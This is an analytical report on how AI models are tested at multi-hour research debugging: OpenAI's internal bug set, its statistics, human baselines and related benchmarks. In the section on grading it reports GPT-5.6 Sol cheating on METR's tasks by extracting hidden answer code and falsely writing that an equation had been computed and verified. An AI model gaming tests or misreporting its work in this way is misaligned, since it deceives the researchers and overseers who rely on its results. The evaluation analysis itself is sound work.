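# AI models on multi-hour research debugging: test results and measured productivity

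## What research debugging is and what a fair comparison with experts needs

Research debugging is finding and fixing the cause of a wrong or unexpected result in an experiment. In machine learning, an experiment usually means training a model with some change, such as different data or a different training method, and measuring whether it does better than a model trained without the change. When the result looks strange, the researcher has to find out whether the idea doesn't work or a mistake in the experiment affected the result. That can take an experienced person hours or days.

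AI laboratories have a direct interest in research debugging. OpenAI argues in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for one family of its models, that better debugging could speed up research dramatically, because bugs waste computing time and delay the testing of hypotheses. Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given date, now try to fix such bugs themselves. How often they succeed does not establish whether researchers with access to them get more done.

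### Why these bugs take so long to find

Many research bugs are *silent bugs*, which make a program compute the wrong thing without a crash, a hang or an error message. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) explains that users find it hard to link a suspicious result to a particular fault. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Amazon uses to check its training runs, cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks (the shared software on which researchers build their models). Of those bugs, 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash. In Amazon's own checks of five models on three frameworks, 32 of 61 problems were silent.

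During training, researchers mostly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. A falling loss normally means the model is learning, but it can fall just as smoothly while the model learns from wrongly prepared data or the software saves a damaged copy of the model. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal check can reliably catch every silent bug.

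The cause can be almost anywhere, including the researcher's own code, a configuration file, a data loader that supplies batches in the wrong order, or a chip that occasionally returns a wrong number. Large training runs split the work across many GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, which introduces other kinds of faults. *TTrace* (2025) catalogues silent bugs such as operations that use outdated or wrongly scaled inputs, and processors that exchange results in the wrong order.

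*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ByteDance that shows how difficult research debugging can be. More than 3,000 steps into a training run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert went off for the gradient norm, which measures the size of the correction indicated at each training step. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, switching settings and swapping components, but made no progress. The cause was a timing fault in one small piece of GPU code, which corrupted a few rows of one table when rare patterns of text came up. The losses of the faulty run and a correct one were identical up to step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 at step 3,081.

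Zhou and colleagues give several reasons why cases like this take so long. Each rerun of a big job uses expensive machine time, so developers can afford only a few. The loss and the gradient norm each summarize millions of operations, so a small error is hard to see in them. Harmless numerical variation between runs looks much like the first sign of a fault, and the same symptom can have many causes. On one production platform that Wen and colleagues cite, an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours to diagnose on average, and more than a day in 41.9% of cases. Escalated failures are presumably the harder ones, and they include crashes, so the typical bug probably takes less time.

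An undetected bug can also distort a scientific conclusion. When Hugging Face built its small language model SmolLM3, its researchers compared three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Two of them looked good on a small model but became unstable more often on a larger one, and the team chose the third. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a bug that the team discovered only after the comparison may have caused the instability, though nobody has confirmed this. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) traces this small bug to random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Processors that should each have had their own seed all used the same one. The team noticed the bug after training on a trillion tokens (pieces of words), when the model was performing worse than expected, and had to restart the run.

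### An invented example

The following case is made up, but its faults are of ordinary kinds.

A researcher trains small language models on a set of maths exercises and suspects that near-duplicates in the set hurt the models' performance. In March she trained a model on the full set, and it solved 52% of a maths test. In June she removes the near-duplicates and trains a new model for eight hours. It solves 41%. The run didn't crash, and the loss fell as smoothly as in March.

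Eleven points is a large drop for taking out repeats, so she writes down what might explain it other than her idea being bad.

| Possible cause | Where it lies | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removed whole topics | Data | Count exercises by topic, before and after | 20 minutes |
| Fewer exercises meant fewer training steps | Configuration | Train again with March's number of steps | 8 hours |
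| A faulty GPU corrupted the run | Hardware | Train again on another machine | 8 hours |
| The scoring program has changed | Code | Score the March model again | 10 minutes |
| The training software has changed | Code | Train on the full set again | 8 hours |

The topic counts look normal. Overnight she trains with March's number of steps, using a different machine to test the GPU in the same run, and gets 42%. Neither the steps nor the GPU explains the drop. The next night she trains on the full March set with June's software and gets 40%. The same data gave 52% in March, so the filter didn't cause the drop. The saved March model still scores 52%, so the scoring program didn't cause it either. Something in the training software changed between March and June.

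She then reads the model's output. The model solves an exercise correctly, but it does not stop there and makes up a second exercise. The scoring program takes the last number in the output, so it marks the answer wrong. To find out why the model does not stop, she prints one training example as the software prepares it. The loss mask selects which tokens count towards the training loss. In March the mask included the marker that ends an answer. Since a library update in May, it has left that marker out, so the model never learns to produce it.

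The fix is one line. She retrains both models, and the one trained on the full set scores 52% while the one trained on the filtered set scores 55%. Her idea seems to work after all, but the three-point difference could still be luck, so she would want to repeat the runs.

Diagnosis took her three working days and two overnight runs. If she had read the model's answers on the first morning, she might have needed only an hour or two. Much of the skill lies in choosing the next test, and a quick look at the raw output is often more useful than another run. Amazon's system catches this fault before training starts. Wen and colleagues compare every row of prepared data with a reference built from the model's official template, and a row passes only if its tokens and labels match exactly. When a run has already failed, they work much as she did, repeating checks at a smaller scale or with one setting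 changed until they isolate the fault.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose an AI model finds the missing marker. People who then say that it "can do" research debugging may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the model can solve the task at all. To test this, testers usually examine an agent, an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents are harder to test than a model that answers one question, because they call tools, change files and adapt to the results. The software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its steps is called a harness. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise it without any change to the model.

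A fair comparison also depends on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. Some testers instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model has an independent 30% chance of success on every attempt, its pass@1 is 30%, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time. The extra attempts help a researcher only if she can easily tell which of the five diagnoses is right, and with a silent bug she often can't without a new run.

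A stronger claim is that the model solves the task as reliably, quickly and cheaply as an expert. Testing this claim requires a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. Time and money matter as much as success. An agent that launches an eight-hour run for every row of the table above may reach the right answer but spend more than any laboratory would let a person spend.

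METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, puts human time and model success on one scale. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, time people on each task, run the agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve:

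p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the agent's horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

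The strongest claim is that having the model makes the expert's whole work faster. A productivity gain means more finished work of the same quality for the same human time. It depends on how long the researcher takes to explain the problem, how much checking the answer needs, and how much of her week she spends debugging, none of which a test of the model alone can measure. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people may use AI. If the researchers chose for themselves, they might use AI on the easy bugs, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Success on tests does not always come with gains at work. Joel Becker of METR discussed both in a talk at an AI Engineer conference, including a trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI than without it.

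A selection effect, in which the tasks or people in a study differ from those left out, can distort the evidence for any of these claims. For example, OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, but its researchers had already solved all of them, so the test excludes bugs that no one solved.

### Who the humans are

"Human level" is meaningless unless the comparison group is specified. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools, which is sensible for any comparison. It also proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study of general abilities, but for research debugging the human baseline would be close to zero, since most adults could not begin to work on the loss-mask bug.

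Experts also differ from one another, and much of the difference comes from context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use on a task but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. A maintainer, someone who looks after a body of code, remembers its past bugs, knows where to look, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. In the invented example, a colleague who remembered the library update in May might have checked the training software first.

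METR measured this gap by asking outside contractors to fix problems that the maintainers of one of its own code repositories had already fixed during their regular work. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem, a plotting step that failed because a file was missing, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were fully acceptable. A change to a statistical procedure took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed corrections before use.

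That range rests on only four comparisons. The contractors in METR's pool were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but some did not know the tools or methods used in this code. One question was "what is bootstrapping again?", about a standard statistical technique. Part of the gap therefore comes from missing general knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the code. A newcomer as skilled as the experts would probably lose less time than the contractors did, but the data don't show how much less.

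Even so, the choice of baseline can determine whether an agent looks faster or slower than a person. An agent that repaired the plotting step in half an hour would be far faster than the contractor but six times slower than the maintainer. The contractor is the better comparison if a laboratory wants to know whether an agent could take the place of a new hire, but when the question is whether the agent saves time for the researcher who built the experiment, the only relevant baseline is that researcher's own time.

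Timing people also introduces distortions. METR rates a task by the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts and drops the failures. If one person solves a bug in one hour, another solves it in four, and a third gives up after eight, the rating is two hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, for which often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They did so because their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to better-paid work, so many failures were poor evidence of a task's difficulty.

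Readers can correct for such choices only if the testers report them. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations against a checklist and judged that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI robustly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, lists details that would be equally useful in reports of debugging tests: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the statistical uncertainty of their scores, and any difference between what the people and the AI had to do. Reports of research debugging tests should also state what the people and the AI each knew about the experiment before the timed work began.

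## OpenAI's tests built from its own research bugs

OpenAI has built two tests from bugs that delayed its own researchers. Its models solved almost none of the bugs on the earlier test, which it has since withdrawn. On the later one, GPT-6 Astra solved about 78% in September 2026. Better models don't account for all of this difference, because GPT-5.5, an older model, scored about 48 points higher on the later test than on the earlier one.

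### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI made the earlier test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from research and engineering problems that had each delayed one of its projects by at least a day. The model received the relevant code and the files left by the affected run, and had to explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI graded one attempt per problem (pass@1).

Scores stayed very low from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.5, whose reported score was 1.7%. People could cite these scores as evidence that AI models could not yet do research debugging.

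In July 2026 OpenAI dropped the test from its system card for GPT-5.6 after its review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the overall results harder to interpret. It did not publish how many problems had this defect, or which ones. A problem could be unsolvable because the model lacks evidence that the original developers had. For example, the ByteDance developers who chased a timing fault for five days needed repeated runs on about a thousand GPUs. A model that gets only the code and the loss curves from a case like that may be unable to tell the true cause from several other plausible ones.

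How much does this change the meaning of the low scores? Suppose a share u of the problems is impossible, and a model solves a share s of the others. Then

score = (1 − u) × s

If half of the problems were impossible, a score of 1.7% would mean that GPT-5.5 solved 3.4% of the possible ones, which is still very poor. For its true success rate to have been 50%, nearly 97% of the problems would have to be impossible, far more than "some" suggests. The defect makes the old scores too low by an unknown factor, but GPT-5.5's corrected score would probably still be low.

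GPT-5.5 scored 50% on the replacement test. The model was the same or nearly so (OpenAI warns that it sometimes uses later versions of older models for comparisons), so the difference from its old score must come mostly from the tests: easier bugs, more helpful files, a better harness, more generous grading, or some mixture. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed. A chart that ran from 1.7% on the old test to 78% on the new one would therefore mainly show the change of test, and only scores on the same test can show progress.

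### What the 41 bugs test

The replacement, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, tests whether a model can find and fix 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI. Each bug originally took experienced researchers there hours to days to fix.

OpenAI tests debugging partly because bugs waste time and partly because it expects debugging to be an early bellwether, a skill that improves before other research skills do. Many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but don't require building new infrastructure. OpenAI's expectation seems right, since an agent can read ten thousand lines of code and a week of logs without getting tired, and a bug, unlike a research idea, usually has a definite answer. But if debugging does improve early, a high score on it is weak evidence about skills that come later, such as choosing which experiment to run. For example, GPT-5.6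 Sol, the largest model of its family, scored 68.3% on the debugging test but far lower on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model.

The evaluation also includes six alignment-auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover a problem that OpenAI's staff had found in real experiments. The problem is either misaligned behaviour (a model doing something its developers did not want) or a bad training environment (a setting in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for the wrong thing). OpenAI does not tell the model what to look for, whereas in ordinary debugging someone has already noticed that a number looks odd.

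OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a flaw that shows what such an audit involves, though it comes from a biology test and OpenAI does not list it among the six tasks. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI deliberately did not tell them that only one would. Some interim versions of its models worked this out from the name of a setting on the test machine, which included "single_true". The leak caused no crashes or obviously wrong scores, and OpenAI found it by analysing transcripts of the models' work. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of the leak.

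OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the six auditing tasks are among the 41 or additional to them. Astra's score of 78.05% is 32 out of 41 to two decimal places. No whole number out of 47 gives that percentage, and neither does any out of 35, which would be the number of ordinary bugs if the 41 included the six. So the headline score most likely covers 41 items, and the six auditing tasks are either among them or scored separately.

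### The scores so far

OpenAI published the first set of scores on 9 July 2026 in *GPT-5.6* (2026), its launch post for the general release of the GPT-5.6 models. The models come in three sizes, listed from most to least expensive: Sol, Terra, and Luna. Astra's score followed on 3 September. The intervals in the table, explained below, are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Score published | Score | 95% interval |
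|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 50% | 35–65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 50.8% | 36–65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 67.8% | 53–80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 68.3% | 53–80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 78.05% | 63–88% |

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4, an even older model, and reports that Sol and Terra did meaningfully better than it. The share of bugs left unsolved fell from half with GPT-5.5 to a little over a fifth with Astra.

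Terra scored surprisingly close to Sol on these bugs, within half a point, at half the price per token. Terra costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for Sol. Luna matched GPT-5.5 at a fifth of its price per token. If Luna and GPT-5.5 use similar numbers of tokens on a bug, the cost of debugging at that level fell by about 80% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. That assumption is far from certain, because a cheaper model may take more steps to reach the same answer.

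Newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September, and each scored slightly lower than the GPT-5.6 model of the same name. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the cheaper models had improved as Astra had by then.

Three of the scores don't correspond to a whole number of bugs, as they should if each model made one attempt at each of the 41 bugs. A score of 50% equals 20.5 bugs, Luna's score equals 20.8 and Terra's 27.8. Sol's 68.3% does match a whole number (28 of 41), as does Astra's score. OpenAI probably averaged over several attempts at each bug, or gave partial credit, or lost a few runs to technical faults. It is therefore safer to say that Astra's score is equivalent to 32 of 41 than that Astra solved 32 particular bugs and failed nine.

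### How much could be luck

Forty-one is a small number. If OpenAI had happened to collect a different 41 bugs of the same general kind, Astra would have got a different score. A confidence interval gives a range for the success rate on the whole population of such bugs. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed score, n is the number of bugs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 32/41 and n = 41, the centre is 75.6% and the margin is 12.4 points, so the interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Astra might therefore fail on anywhere from about 12% to 37% of similar bugs.

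The calculation treats the 41 bugs as a random sample, which they are not. OpenAI has not explained how it chose them. Averaging over repeated attempts would not help much, because it reduces only the random variation in results on each bug. The variation from which bugs were included would remain, and it is probably larger.

All the models worked on the same bugs, so an unusually easy set would have raised all their scores together. The overlapping intervals in the table therefore don't show that the models might be equally good. The right way to compare two models is to count only the bugs that one solved and the other didn't. If the two are equally good, each of these bugs is equally likely to have been solved by either model.

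If we treat Sol's and Astra's scores as 28 and 32 solved bugs, the result most favourable to Astra is that it solved every bug Sol did and four more. If the two models were equally good, four bugs that only one of them solved would all go to the same model one time in eight. So even in this case, Astra's improvement over Sol could easily be luck, whatever OpenAI means by calling the gain meaningful.

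The evidence for an improvement over GPT-5.5 is much stronger. Assuming GPT-5.5 solved 20 or 21 bugs, the chance of so lopsided a result between equally capable models depends on which bugs each one solved. It is about 0.1% or less if Astra solved every bug that GPT-5.5 did, and around 4 to 6% if all nine of Astra's failures were bugs that GPT-5.5 had solved. Stronger models usually keep most of what weaker ones could do, so the true figure is probably near the low end. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing which model solved which bug, without revealing anything about the bugs themselves.

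### No expert took the test

The set contains only bugs that OpenAI's researchers had already fixed, so their 100% score is a selection effect and not a fair human baseline for Astra's 78%.

The fixes also came from the people best placed to find them. METR's outside contractors took much longer than maintainers, so an equally experienced OpenAI researcher from another team might well fail to solve some of the 41 problems within a day. The number is unknown because OpenAI has not reported a timed test of the set with researchers new to the problems.

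OpenAI has given biology tests to human experts, and their low scores are a reason not to assume that experts score close to 100%. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The task is to find what went wrong, so it is a kind of research debugging. OpenAI then gave the 156 questions to 12 other experts with PhDs, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. On a set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%.

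These questions differ from software bugs. The experts couldn't rerun the experiment, whereas a programmer can often test a guess in minutes, and they weren't spending days on a problem that blocked their own work. Still, people who know a field well can do badly on someone else's failed experiment. Astra's 78% would look extraordinary if outside researchers solved 50% of OpenAI's bugs in a working day, but more like the work of a useful junior colleague if they solved 95%. What OpenAI has published is consistent with either result.

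Time is just as hard to compare. "Hours to days" might mean hours of concentrated work, or the total time from first suspecting a bug to fixing it, including meetings, nights and waits for GPUs. OpenAI's description also doesn't give the time or cost of the models' attempts, so a fix that took twenty minutes would get the same score as one that took ten hours and many GPUs.

Being asked to debug an experiment probably also helps the models, because they can presumably infer from the request that there is a bug. A researcher with a strange result has to work out whether there is one at all. The auditing tasks are closer to the researcher's situation, so separate scores for them would be useful.

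### What counts as solved

The missing end marker example also shows why the grading method matters. The trained model answered correctly but then generated another exercise, so the scoring program picked up the wrong number. An agent could bring the score back up to 52% by making the scoring program read the first answer instead of the last. But the training mask would still leave out the end marker, and the model would still keep generating text after its answer. This repair would pass a grader that checks only whether the score recovers, but it would fail one that compares the agent's diagnosis with the researcher's.

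OpenAI has published little about which kind of grader it uses for the debugging test. It describes the test as finding and resolving bugs, but its comment on the results mentions a better ability to "identify likely causes of failures", which is easier. For its test of post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one), OpenAI explains that another AI model looks for cheating and gives it a score of zero, but it offers no comparable explanation for the debugging test.

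When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model cheated so often that the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimates of about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. With those attempts left out, METR's estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A model could cheat in a similar way on a bug that somebody has already fixed, since the fix may exist in a later version of the code or in a colleague's notes. OpenAI may well have removed all such traces, but outsiders can't check because they can't inspect the test set.

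Thezvi also quotes an incident from the card in which Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this hadn't happened. When a user challenged it, Sol found that the script assigned the known target value without calculating anything. In effect, Sol had hidden the kind of silent bug that a debugging agent should expose. Astra appears to behave better. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

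Scores on OpenAI-Proof Q&A may understate the models' ability, because OpenAI has not stated that all 41 bugs are solvable with the material the models get. If four were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 90%, and Astra would have solved 32 of the 37 solvable bugs, or 86%.

Only OpenAI's models have published scores on the set. In the July launch post, OpenAI's coding tables include Anthropic's and Google's models, but its self-improvement table contains only its own. Thezvi complains that AI companies mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, which leaves readers unsure whether a score is good. He wants the companies to test one another's models. That would be awkward for a debugging set made of confidential code, though an independent tester working inside OpenAI could do it.

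### Why the rise still counts

Despite the many gaps, the test is worth considering because it has qualities that most public tests lack.

The bugs arose in OpenAI's own research, and each one delayed an experienced researcher by hours or more. The faults that delay real research come from combinations that nobody thought of, so they tend to be harder to guess than planted bugs, which somebody had to think up.

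The set is also private. Models train on public text, which eventually includes any public test. OpenAI ran into this with Astra on a public test of security flaws, where the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Bugs from inside OpenAI are less likely to appear in a model's training data, though they could if OpenAI trained its models on its own code and discussions.

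The way OpenAI selected the bugs may make the set harder for models than a typical week of debugging. OpenAI's researchers use AI models to diagnose failures in their daily work, and a bug that a model solves in ten minutes never becomes one that took "hours to days", so it never enters the set. If any of the 41 bugs date from a time when researchers already worked this way, they are probably bugs that the models of the day had failed to solve. OpenAI hasn't published the dates, so this could be a large effect or none.

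OpenAI ran the same set on several models, and they ranked roughly as expected. The cheapest GPT-5.6 model did about as well as the previous flagship, the two larger ones did clearly better, and Astra did best. Weak grading could raise all the scores, but it would not produce this order by itself unless the stronger models' main advantage was in fooling the grader. That is plausible after what METR found with Sol, but less likely for Astra, the top scorer, if OpenAI's tests of its behaviour are right.

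OpenAI says its test results are a lower bound, because a better harness, better prompts or more time might improve them. This is true of nearly every AI evaluation. But it applies only to the bugs a model failed, and the grader could still have wrongly passed some of the model's other attempts.

OpenAI's models probably got substantially better at this kind of bug between GPT-5.5 and Astra, but it is uncertain how much they improved and how Astra compares with a person. OpenAI concluded in September that research debugging "remains not fully solved".

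### The combined index

OpenAI includes the debugging score in a combined score called the RSI Index. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could improve itself and that each improvement would make it better at making the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the index covers debugging research systems, optimising kernels (the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips) and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments, and improving another model.

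GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 on the index, Terra 56.3, Luna 41.9 and GPT-5.5 41.7. In its July launch post, OpenAI highlighted Sol's 16.2-point gain over GPT-5.5 and described the model as "accelerating internal research across the board". The index cannot support the claim about internal research, because it summarises how models perform on test tasks and does not measure how quickly OpenAI's researchers work.

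It is unclear what a point on the index means. OpenAI published four component scores alongside it: debugging, kernels, small-model training and post-training. GPT-5.5 beat Luna on three of the four, by 7 points on kernels and 9 on post-training, and lost by less than a point on debugging. Luna is still slightly ahead on the index, so the index can't be a plain average of these four scores. The suite has a fifth test, built from machine-learning competitions, but the post gives no scores for it. The index can't be a plain average of all five either, because even a perfect 100 on the fifth test would lift Luna's average only to 40.9, which is below its index score. OpenAI must be weighting the parts, rescaling them, or including something else.

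Thezvi saw "incremental but clear jumps" on all of the separate tests, in line with what he expected from a new version. The separate scores are the better guide. They show that Sol gained 18 points on debugging and 32 on kernels, whereas 16.2 points on an unexplained scale could result from almost any mixture of gains and losses.

### The High threshold for AI self-improvement

OpenAI runs these tests to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for tracking AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. AI self-improvement is one of the categories it tracks. A model that reaches either of the framework's two levels, High or Critical, requires additional safeguards. For self-improvement, High means roughly that a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked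 in 2024. Critical concerns AI research that runs without people.

High is therefore defined by what happens to researchers' work, and a test score can serve only as a proxy for it. OpenAI handles this with what it calls an indicative threshold, a score on a particular test that would suggest the model may have reached the level. Astra's 78.05% on the debugging test is below that line, and OpenAI determined that Astra does not reach High in self-improvement. (An appendix that it added later in September describes the same result as below the *Critical* threshold. Both can be true, since High is the lower of the two.)

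One more success would have raised Astra's score to 80.5%. If the threshold is between 78% and 88%, it falls inside Astra's confidence interval, and 41 bugs are too few to show whether the model's real success rate is above or below it. The debugging test alone therefore can't justify OpenAI's decision, though the decision may still be right.

OpenAI also doesn't treat thresholds like this as automatic. In biology, Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution even though the model fell short on the fourth. OpenAI based those biology thresholds on experts' measured scores. On TroubleshootingBench, for instance, the threshold is 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Its system cards give no human measurement behind the debugging threshold, so it isn't clear why that score should separate models that match a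 mid-career engineer from those that don't. OpenAI could get such a measurement by timing researchers on bugs that were new to them.

Outside checks on this category still depend heavily on OpenAI. METR judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold. Because the cheating had spoiled its own measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion is plausible, and it concerns a much higher threshold than High, but it doesn't independently confirm the scores.

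OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests for the new versions of Sol and Luna that it released for ChatGPT on 6 August. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), explains that the new Sol performed much like the July version on several measures of intelligence, and the July version had been below High. Skipping the tests is sensible for a minor update, but it would be riskier for a successor to Astra, which is below the High threshold by a much smaller margin.

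## Research engineering tests with measured human scores

OpenAI has not published timed human results for its 41 bugs, so comparisons with people have to come from other tests. The best of these cover research engineering, which means writing, running and speeding up the code behind experiments. In 2024 and early 2025, agents beat experts on such tests under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. Models have since passed nearly every run of the oldest test, and one has sped up training code far more than a skilled person does in a working day. But in most of these tests the agent tries to raise a score, whereas research debugging means working out why a score is wrong.

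### RE-Bench and PaperBench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) contains seven automatically scored research engineering problems, on which METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts overtook them when both had longer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile on six of the problems, with eight hours for each.

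In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent has to rebuild the experiments in a recent machine-learning paper without the original code. The testers then run the agent's program on a fresh machine, so the agent can't earn credit just by typing in the paper's numbers. An AI judge checks the results against a list of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write and that the agent never sees. The lists for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total. The best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0% of the requirements, weighted by importance.

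For the human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. On the three papers where the human work continued for 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

The comparison favours the people somewhat. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and after a week only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued, so the 41.4% is the score of the best of three people, while o1's results are averages over repeated runs. The participants could also use the versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot available at the time. However, their recorded hours included experiments that ran overnight, so 48 recorded hours meant less than 48 hours of human attention.

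### Why the ranking depended on the time allowed

o1 gained most of its points in the first hour and then hardly improved. The people scored little in the first few hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve what it had written.

Part of the problem was that most models stopped well before the 12-hour limit, with a message saying they had finished or were stuck. When the testers removed the option to stop early and told the models to work in small steps, o1's score on the full set of papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. This suggests o1 had been wasting much of its 12 hours, but tripling the limit to 36 hours added less than two more points. The same change of instructions lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 16.1%, which shows how much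 a result can depend on whether the harness suits the model.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found a later plateau with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. They took five papers that had won distinctions at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The human comparison is each paper's original result, though nobody recorded how long that result took to achieve.

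The GPT-5 agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the older methods in one of 15 runs. In that run, which was on explaining a model's predictions about time series, it scored 0.589 against the original authors' 0.463. Its scores mostly stopped rising after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and another $10 of model use, but the results didn't improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

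To test whether the agent lacked good ideas, the researchers gave it a brief description of the original authors' method. In two cases it built a working version that still scored below the older methods, so carrying out an idea was apparently harder for it than coming up with one.

One of these runs failed because of a silent bug of the kind that research debugging should catch. The method needed a generator to produce artificial experience for the model to learn from. The agent's plan described this correctly, but the generator never produced anything. The log showed an empty store of artificial examples at every checkpoint, so a researcher who checked it would have known where to start debugging. The agent trained the model anyway, reaching an average return of 71, compared with 4,101 in the original paper.

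The agents also misjudged whether jobs that produced no output were still working. In one run, the agent checked on a training job more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled. In another, it took empty logs as proof of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes.

These failures help explain why people gained more from extra time. Early in a project, fast coding earns most of the points. Later, progress depends on noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause and changing the plan, which experts did much better than these agents. Scores plateaued after about one hour for o1 and nine for GPT-5, but the tests were too different to treat that as a measurement of progress. Both models are now well behind the frontier.

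### What later models score

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles results from METR's public logs for 36 newer and older models and model versions on the seven environments. It reduces each run to a pass or a fail.

| Model | Released | RE-Bench runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
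| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

The pass mark must be fairly high, because DeepSeek-V3 passed no runs even though METR had placed it at the 24th percentile of experts. Presumably a good share of the experts' attempts would have failed too. Opus 4.6 therefore looks at least competitive with the experts on these tasks, but the compilation includes no human results to confirm this.

The test has only seven environments, so two that happen to suit a model can raise its score by almost 30 points. GPT-5.3-Codex, though newer than GPT-5, passed only 25% of its runs. The task instructions are also public, so recent models may have seen them in training. One model passes 97% of the time, so the test can't show whether that model's successors are better.

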